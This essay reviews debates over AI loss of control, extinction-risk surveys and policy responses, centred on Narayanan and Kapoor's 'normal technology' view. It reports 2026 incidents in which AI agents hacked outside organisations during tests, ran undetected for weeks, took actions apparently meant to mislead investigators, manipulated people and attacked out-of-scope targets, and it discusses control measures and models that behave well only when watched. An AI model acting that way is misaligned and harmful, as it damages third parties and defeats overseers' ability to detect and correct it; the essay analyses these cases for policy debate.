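Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* (December 2025) argues that when some organizations deploy capable but risky AI, competition makes others feel they have to do the same. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own history of industrial safety, garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies neglected safety as long as others bore the costs, and stopped when regulation made them pay. So the market favours well-controlled AI only if careless companies bear the losses they cause. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier loses its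 own money, but one whose agent breaks into someone else's computers may lose very little.

### Mossad or not Mossad

The AI Futures Project doubts that such controls would hold a much more capable AI, and it explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens. He divides all security problems by whether your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password will probably protect you from other enemies, but nothing you do will save you from Mossad. The group compares Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy to relying on https, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages. Its own strategy is to avoid "having Mossad want to kill us in the first place".

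In the group's AI 2027 scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. The group also thinks such methods might work indefinitely if AI stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", with little ability to pursue goals by itself. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than that, and think control will still work.

The comparison with Mossad assumes a lot. Mossad is frightening because it has money, trained staff and a state to protect it, whereas an AI in a company's data centre starts with only the access that people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's whole plan is to keep that access small. Advice to avoid making an enemy is also of little use unless somebody knows how to follow it. The group itself worries that alignment may be so hard that, without a concerted effort, every AI will end up misaligned. In the worst branch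 of its scenario, the United States and China use misaligned AIs to defend themselves against each other, and the two AIs make a deal.

Intelligence agencies use both approaches. They vet their officers, and they apply least privilege by letting each officer see only the secrets the job requires. An AI company could do the same, so the practical question is how much to spend on each.

Scharfman goes further than the AI Futures Project. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, she calls it "deeply wrong" to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. There was little evidence from real systems to settle the question when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2025, but there was a good deal more by autumn 2026.

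### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent but didn't know whose. TechCentral.ie reported that the intrusion involved more than 17,000 actions, some of which seemed intended to mislead investigators. OpenAI said on 21 July that two of its models were responsible.

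The models had been taking a test of 898 hacking puzzles. According to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased internal OpenAI model. METR's report of August 2026 counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' unauthorized message board. Scientific American noted that the known damage was limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) adds that no person knew of the attack or approved it, but the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers and didn't copy themselves elsewhere.

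Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models, one of them internal, had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Malicious software that one of the models published ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, and Azhar (2026) wrote in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that OpenAI had identified six more of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses a Claude agent that tried to manipulate people during a hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted.

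These incidents count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. Most of these models were being tested, and OpenAI's customers had never used the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Their answer to the paperclip argument also assumes that a system reveals its faults in minor roles, where it can't do much harm, but these agents did real harm in a test, which was such a role. If running agents in a test counts as deploying them, slow diffusion no longer gives people time to respond, since a company can run a test like this without waiting for customers or regulators.

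In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and later that week paused other work, including training and testing, in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

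Companies that cared only about winning a race wouldn't have done this. A sceptic can also point out that an outside group took part in the investigation after Hugging Face, and that OpenAI and METR both published reports. But the victim noticed the attack before the company whose agents had carried it out did. Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president quoted in Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, was troubled that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks". The September incident happened only 23 days after OpenAI resumed its largest run.

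### Negligence or a new kind of problem

People who work in security tend to blame the companies. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of rogue models suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

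Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people had been doing it for years. But the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Saxe and Khlaaf could both be right. If precautions that were adequate for years stopped being adequate when the models improved, OpenAI should have noticed, but the precautions it adopts now may also become inadequate as the models improve further.

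OpenAI had removed some of the models' usual guardrails for the test, which the safety researcher David Krueger compares, in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, to taking the handcuffs off a group of prisoners to see how they behave. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how the models would have acted with the guardrails on, but better evidence about what they do without them. This matters because control is supposed to work even when a model's own restraint fails.

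Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to defend itself. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face had to use Chinese models because OpenAI and Anthropic had limited the cybersecurity abilities of their leading models at the Trump administration's insistence. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their essay that such restrictions would hurt defenders. But their confidence that people can turn AI against a rogue system assumes that defenders have access to good AI when they need it.

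### What Narayanan and Kapoor now say

Kapoor and Narayanan admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, 14 September 2026) that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking, while it lagged in others.

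They partly agree with the security experts about the cause of the attack. OpenAI didn't use known control methods that would have prevented it. But they don't think old security methods will be enough for future agents, and they write that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem". They want more research on control, better tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can then keep up with capability.

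This is a bigger change than they make it sound. The essay said that keeping control of AI wouldn't require technical breakthroughs, and a year before the new piece they wrote that it didn't seem particularly hard. Their position now depends on investment that companies may not make and research that may not succeed. They have moved closer to Scharfman and the AI Futures Project, but unlike most safety researchers, they still think additional spending on control will do more good than additional spending on alignment.

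Their view of the market has also shifted. In 2025, they predicted that control would become a large part of human work, mainly because of market forces. In 2026, they write that it should become both a job of its own and part of every job, as cybersecurity has. They also want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Liability would help with the problem that the steamboat companies illustrate by making careless companies pay, but it would not address a disaster that left nobody to sue.

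Kapoor and Narayanan do claim one success for their continuity hypothesis, which is that dangerous behaviour will appear in mild forms before catastrophic ones. In this case, they say, everybody learned about rogue agents while the agents were still "far from causing serious harm" and bad at covering their tracks. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, fears that people will get only one chance to deal with the biggest risk.

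The evidence so far does favour continuity, but we hear only about the agents that fail to hide what they did. If others succeeded, the public record would look the same. Warnings could also become rarer without the danger shrinking. Developers who train a model not to repeat what they caught it doing may get a model that behaves well, or one that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Mild early failures are therefore useful only if the fixes don't teach the next system to hide them, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly.

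Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction to the incidents as fierce and credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure. They say that a test of their framework's usefulness is whether companies change their behaviour. Two weeks later, OpenAI had paused much of its work on its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts in their favour. But the company had also had the September incident, which suggests that its controls were still inadequate two months after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place, and it will judge for itself whether they are good enough.

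## Expert surveys and probabilities of extinction

People who fear that AI will escape human control often express the danger as a probability. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody knows how, and think this makes the 10% figure useless to governments.

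Chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil* opens with the section "What Do the Experts Think?". Narayanan and Kapoor gave their objections at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a newsletter essay from July 2024, two months before the book. They object that governments might restrict people's freedom because of probabilities of extinction that nobody can justify. They don't mind researchers forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events.

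### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group invited everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 people, about 15% of those invited, responded. About half of the respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high answers, up to 100%.

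The other respondents saw one of two variants of the question. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%. But when AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Because each person saw only one version, the answers are inconsistent only across the group.

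The answer format can affect estimates even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was about 750,000 times lower among people who answered in the form "1 in X".

Narayanan and Kapoor also mention criticism that worried researchers may have been more likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps one in ten non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, which would be eight or nine of every 100 researchers invited. If they had all answered 0% and the other non-respondents had answered like the respondents, the median for all 100 would fall at about the 45th percentile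 of the actual answers, which was also 5%. This rough check suggests that sceptics declining to take part can't explain the result.

AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than people. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the figure. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same answer as everyone else, as we might expect if most of them were guessing.

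The fourth survey came out in September 2026, although researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a response rate of 10% and a sample of 1,580 people for the analysis. The median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of answers were 10% or higher, so the median only just reached 10%. If most people choose round numbers like 5% and 10%, a small change of opinion can double the median.

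The same survey shows that a researcher can give a high probability of extinction without wanting AI development to slow down. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. More of them worried about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%). AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where it finds respondents.

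Other groups give very different answers. Before the speakers began at a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares answers from 241 language models with those of the 2023 respondents. The models learned from a lot of text that repeats such figures, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

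### Car insurance, poker and guesswork

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable model, or personal judgement.

Car insurers estimate risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by about 20%. For AI, people have suggested comparisons including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend line of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but only for the AI that exists now.

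A Texas hold'em player can calculate her odds exactly. If she has four hearts with one card to come, she has seen six cards, and nine of the other 46 are hearts, so her chance of completing the flush is 9/46, or about 20%. To forecast asteroid risk, astronomers use the thousands of small impacts they have observed to estimate how often large ones happen, and they use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power AGI would need, which usually assumes that it needs about as much as the human brain. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control AGI.

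The remaining basis for estimating the probability of extinction is judgement. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind.

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
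| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because the forecasting community overlaps with people who were already worried about extinction. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where the superforecasters were much less worried than the AI experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic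 about their field, but someone who expects rapid progress can be either hopeful or afraid. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

### Whether a track record helps

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record may not be enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a number, because skill in one subject may not carry over to another. They say that if somebody who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it.

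Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never forecasts below 1%, so G would give 1% to a disaster whose real chance was one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before their records showed with 95% confidence that F was better.

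This is too pessimistic, because they assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck accounts for most of the difference in their scores. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 events are enough, of which about 800 would have a chance below 1%. An even simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If none does, that person has probably been exaggerating the chances, since accurate forecasts would lead to that result only about 5% of the time.

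Researchers could find out which forecasters overestimate the probability of rare events in general. But a good record on rare floods or coups is weak evidence of skill at forecasting something as unusual as an AI takeover.

### What a number does to a policy

People also disagree about what counts as a high probability of AI doom. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

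The difference matters most when governments weigh costs against benefits. Suppose some restrictions on AI would cost the world $5 trillion in lost benefits and halve the chance of a catastrophe whose damage governments value at $1,000 trillion. On average, the restrictions would avoid damage worth $1,000 trillion multiplied by half the original probability of the catastrophe.

| Probability of catastrophe | Average damage avoided | Worth $5 trillion? |
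| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $50 trillion | Yes, ten times over |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | $15 trillion | Yes |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | $1.9 trillion | No |
| 0.01% | $0.05 trillion | No, it costs 100 times too much |

The restrictions pay for themselves only if the probability is above 1%, so the tournament's two medians lead to opposite decisions.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an official thinks that 10% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right. The ordinary average is about 5%, which easily justifies the restrictions. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.3%, which doesn't. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. For calculating expected cost, though, the ordinary average is correct, because the official thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 10%.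 The highest estimates therefore have most of the influence on the result, which is a good reason to ask how people arrived at them.

The value placed on extinction can have the same effect. If governments counted everyone who might ever be born and valued the loss a thousand times higher, even a 0.01% risk would justify the restrictions ten times over. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else.

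Finally, the calculation assumes that the restrictions reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably make extinction more likely. If the restrictions increased the risk by a tenth instead of halving it, then at a probability of 10% they would add $10 trillion of expected damage to their $5 trillion cost. A high probability of extinction makes the choice of policy more important, but we can't determine the right policy from that probability alone.

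A reader of the 2024 essay raised a related problem. An estimate of the risk from asteroids can leave out human action, because asteroids arrive whatever people do. But people build AI, and companies try to make it controllable as part of building a product. Two experts could estimate the risk from AI at 10% and 1% and disagree only about how hard companies and governments will try to prevent a disaster. A government can't use such an estimate to decide how much to do if the estimate already includes a guess about what the government will do.

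AI Impacts has a more modest defence of its surveys. It accepts that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but says they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. It also argues that every policy is a bet on a guess about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This seems right to me, but it only supports looking into the risk, and a government would need stronger evidence to ban something. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in the other direction when they say that policymakers should ignore such surveys.

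### Asteroids and nuclear war

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could show whether it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 as an example of uncertainty that more observation can resolve. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already determined, and the 2% reflected errors in measuring that path, so further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, they think the number mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, which more observation won't resolve. They put the paperclip argument in the same category as YR4 because it relies on assumptions about AI that may turn out to be false.

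The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Someone who knew the whole future would put nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Facts we don't know today, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also settle much of the question. Forecasters don't agree about nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

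The group concedes that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war but calls this a difference of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor had said the same about past cases in 2024, so the question is how large the difference is. The upper quartile of estimates is 2.5 times the lower one for nuclear war and 48 times the lower one for the AI experts in the tournament (12% against 0.25%). The questions and forecasters differed, but a gap this large supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimates for AI are much worse.

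The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative, but the estimated 2% chance of a strike came from a precise model of its orbit and was much better grounded than any estimate of the probability of nuclear war. Calling a risk speculative therefore means that research might settle whether it is real, but doesn't tell us whether its estimated probability is reliable. The 2% estimate was a good reason to make more telescope observations.

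### Waiting for certainty

The AI Futures Project's second objection is that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if "speculative" were a meaningful category. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate about COVID. The "growthers" had noticed how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" thought that the worst forecasts usually fail and that this one relied on unconfirmed assumptions, such as the virus spreading equally well in other countries. Cowen leaned towards the growthers, who turned out to be right. The group says that people should have acted on their best guess, and accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that anyone who is uncertain enough should behave as if everything were safe.

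The group anticipates the objection that it picked a disaster that happened rather than scares that came to nothing, like the one about Halley's Comet in 1910. It answers that it is asking only for ordinary judgement under uncertainty. A bigger difference between COVID and AI is that people could count COVID cases. If cases double every five days, they multiply by 64 in a month, and anybody could check the following week whether the doubling had continued. People can measure how fast AI's abilities are growing, but no similar count shows how close AI is to escaping human control.

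Waiting for more research on misalignment is reasonable only if the answer will come while people can still act on it. Astronomers had seven years before asteroid 2024 YR4 would arrive, so they could wait for better measurements with little risk. In March 2020, waiting a few weeks to respond to COVID-19 was disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect mild failures of AI to come before serious ones. If they are wrong, the clearest research results could come too late.

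### Risks that the authors do take seriously

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of democracy, which they say become far more important than catastrophic risks if AI is normal technology. Experts have also used their judgement to estimate the probability of some of these harms. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see about a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

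IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10%, including power centralization as well as inequality and unemployment. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. Its sample may also have leaned towards worried people, since two years' work at an AI governance or safety organization was enough to qualify as an expert, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

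Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that inequality and harsh working conditions have a precedent in the Industrial Revolution, while machines taking over has none. That precedent makes it reasonable to expect such harms from AI even without a numerical probability. But the claim that these harms matter more than extinction still depends on how likely and how bad each is. The comparison also applies only "if AI is normal technology", so a government has to judge how likely that is, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to rely on that kind of judgement.

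### Inaction, caution or neither

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates of extinction risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They particularly object to restrictions, because they believe a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

This principle is attractive, but it also works against companies. A reasonable person can reject a company's belief that its powerful new model is safe, and will still bear the consequences if the company is wrong. Leaving AI unrestricted protects the developer's freedom by exposing everyone else to a risk they didn't choose. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the risk is unproven, but so is the models' safety, and the principle doesn't settle who has the burden of proof.

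Another reader of the 2024 essay noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their uncertainty to only one side of the argument. If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Unreliable estimates are a reason to distrust claims on both sides, so by themselves they favour neither inaction nor caution.

Even uncertain estimates make some choices better than others. A government that can't tell whether the risk is 10% or 0.01% should spend more on research that might narrow the range. It should also avoid steps it can't undo, whether they permit AI or restrict it. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it, and a licensing system that protects a few large companies may be very hard to abolish.

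The same reader suggested a second test, that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations might fail it. They want governments to promote the open release of AI models, but they concede in their Knight essay that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

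## Defending against specific threats instead of restricting models

Governments have to make decisions about AI even if nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. In the last few pages of chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should protect the things an attacker would go after, such as email accounts, power stations and the materials for making viruses, and put few limits on AI models themselves. They expect the same protections to work against a criminal, a criminal with a chatbot, and an AI that has escaped control.

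### A global ban on powerful AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries halt work on superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. It argues that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted propaganda and police states, but perhaps not an AI capable of taking power permanently. A milder proposal would let only licensed companies build the most advanced models. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that supporters compare licensing to controls on nuclear weapons or human cloning. They call policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation", and most of their objections to licensing also apply to a ban.

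Their main objection is that nobody could enforce such rules. Many organizations have published their code, data and training methods, so the knowledge is already widespread. Training a leading model costs little by a government's standards, and the cost keeps falling. An agreement might cover any model that needs $100 million of computing to train. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues found for matching GPT-2, an equally capable model will cost about $1 million five years later, which thousands of organizations could afford.

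In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These controls have been at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. They see no equivalent for AI, and say that rival countries can match the leading models within months.

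*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could enforce a ban by monitoring chips, because a dangerous project would need so many in one place that it would be easy to find and inspect. But that estimate assumes the algorithms of August 2025. If a dangerous project needed 100,000 chips then, and algorithms kept improving 2.5-fold a year, it would need only about 1,000 by 2030. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites unless the ban also stopped research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this kind of escalation, writing that enforcement would require "increasingly draconian measures". A ban would probably also slow the improvement of algorithms, though, so control might erode more slowly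 than in this example.

Some countries might refuse to join a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that leaders sometimes risk war but don't pursue their own destruction. They accept that a reckless government might gamble if AI had a 95% chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are so bad that no leader who understood them would take the bet. However, most AI researchers' estimates are much closer to 5% than to certainty, so a leader who consulted them might well gamble. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, considers cooperation on AI nearly impossible at present and suggests that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. This is good evidence that governments wouldn't agree to a ban now, but it doesn't show that a ban would be bad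 if they did.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would reduce competition and leave a few companies in control of the market. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could enforce licensing, because rules that everyone ignores don't reduce competition. Both could be true if companies obeyed the rules and dangerous groups didn't. The rules would then still reduce the number of people building powerful AI, and whether that justified the loss of competition would depend on how dangerous the remaining groups were.

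### Why a model can't recognize fraud

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an attacker who uses AI for phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The AI scans social media for employees of a large company who have posted personal information, writes each of them a convincing email, and uses the passwords they give away to get into their accounts.

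They say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. This is true of the first three, which marketing departments also do. Logging in with stolen passwords is malicious, but the model may have no information about where the passwords came from. A payroll clerk and a thief could both ask for a friendly email reminding staff to confirm their bank details by Friday. The model gets the same request from both, and the plan that makes the thief's request part of a crime is in the thief's own software.

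A model could judge its users better if it knew more about them, for example by reading their files and search history. But this would break the principle of least privilege, and an attacker who compromised the model could steal all that information. Controls strict enough to stop attackers would also block ordinary users. So Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't make a model that is impossible to misuse, which they had already argued in a March 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property".

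AI Snake Oil therefore argues that the main defences should be where attacks arrive, which it calls downstream of the model. Email filters catch suspicious messages, browsers warn people about fake websites, operating systems block unauthorized access, and companies train their staff. Engineers developed these defences over decades against human fraudsters.

Suppose a thief sends 10,000 emails. The filter stops 99% of them, so 100 arrive. Ten people type in their passwords, but the company also asks for a code from their phones, which stops nine of the ten thefts, so the thief gets into one account. If AI makes his emails twice as convincing and lets him send ten times as many, he gets into 20. The company could then replace the phone codes with security keys, small devices that respond only to the genuine website. Like the best downstream defences, these keys don't depend on anyone recognizing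 a fake, so the thief would get into almost no accounts, however good his emails were.

Phishing is a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because requests for phishing emails look innocent. Someone who asks how to make a dangerous virus more infectious reveals much more about their purpose. An AI agent that carries out a whole attack also has more reason to refuse than a model that only writes the email, because it has information about the whole plan. Attackers can get around refusals by splitting the work between accounts or using a model without safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse can deter casual attackers. That may not matter much for phishing, which attracts plenty of determined criminals, but it could matter a great deal for weapons that very few people would otherwise know how to make.

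The AI Futures Project, with its comparison to Mossad, thinks such defences would fail against an AI much more capable than people.

### Cyberattacks

In the book, as quoted in Understanding AI, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hackers have long had automatic tools for finding flaws in software. Defenders have the same tools, and an information security industry worth billions of dollars develops most of them. Companies test critical software before they release it, so they say these tools have, on balance, made software safer.

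A fuzzer finds flaws in a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it crash. Google has added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software. In the May 2026 piece, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fuzzers and similar programs have been superhuman at finding flaws for years, and that people could download them freely without causing a disaster. Defenders have an advantage in using them because they have deeper access to their own systems.

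When computer worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often have weak defences. They call Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, and they want governments to help these organisations test their own systems and to pay security experts who report flaws.

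One weakness of the argument about equal tools is that finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Suppose a new tool finds 100 flaws in a program that hospitals use. The developer has the same tool and repairs them all within two weeks. One hospital installs the update the next day, but another takes six months because it can't switch off its equipment. Attackers who have the tool, or who study the update to see what it repaired, have almost half a year to break into the second hospital.

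Slow diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a source of safety elsewhere, is a danger here. They acknowledge in the May piece that attackers don't have to go through organizations' slow process for adopting technology. Because defenders do, an improvement that in principle helps both sides equally can help attackers first.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show how fast AI is improving at hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. In September, it reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters that normally block hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside the test's scope, without being asked, in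 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

These tests took place entirely in simulation and measured only attack. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to measure the balance between attack and defence instead. A model with these skills could also help a company find weaknesses in its own software. But the results are a problem for their idea of giving defenders powerful AI. If a hospital used such a model without filters to test its own network, the model might attack somebody else's.

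OpenAI restricted access to these abilities. On 1 September 2026, it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to expand access through its Daybreak programme.

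OpenAI's restriction is a small, voluntary form of nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that such restrictions hurt defenders, because determined attackers can train their own models. In May 2026, they granted that restricting access might help in the short run, but said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, the restriction gives defenders a few months to prepare. That would be plenty of time for the software developer in the example but not for the slower hospital, which would also need the kind of public investment that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

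### Engineered pandemics

Narayanan and Kapoor also want to defend against biological threats with measures outside the AI model. They write in the book that laboratories can already create viruses capable of causing a pandemic, and that a laboratory leak remains a plausible origin of COVID. Better laboratory security would reduce the risk of leaks and also protect against AI-aided pandemics. They want governments to regulate the laboratory components needed to engineer viruses.

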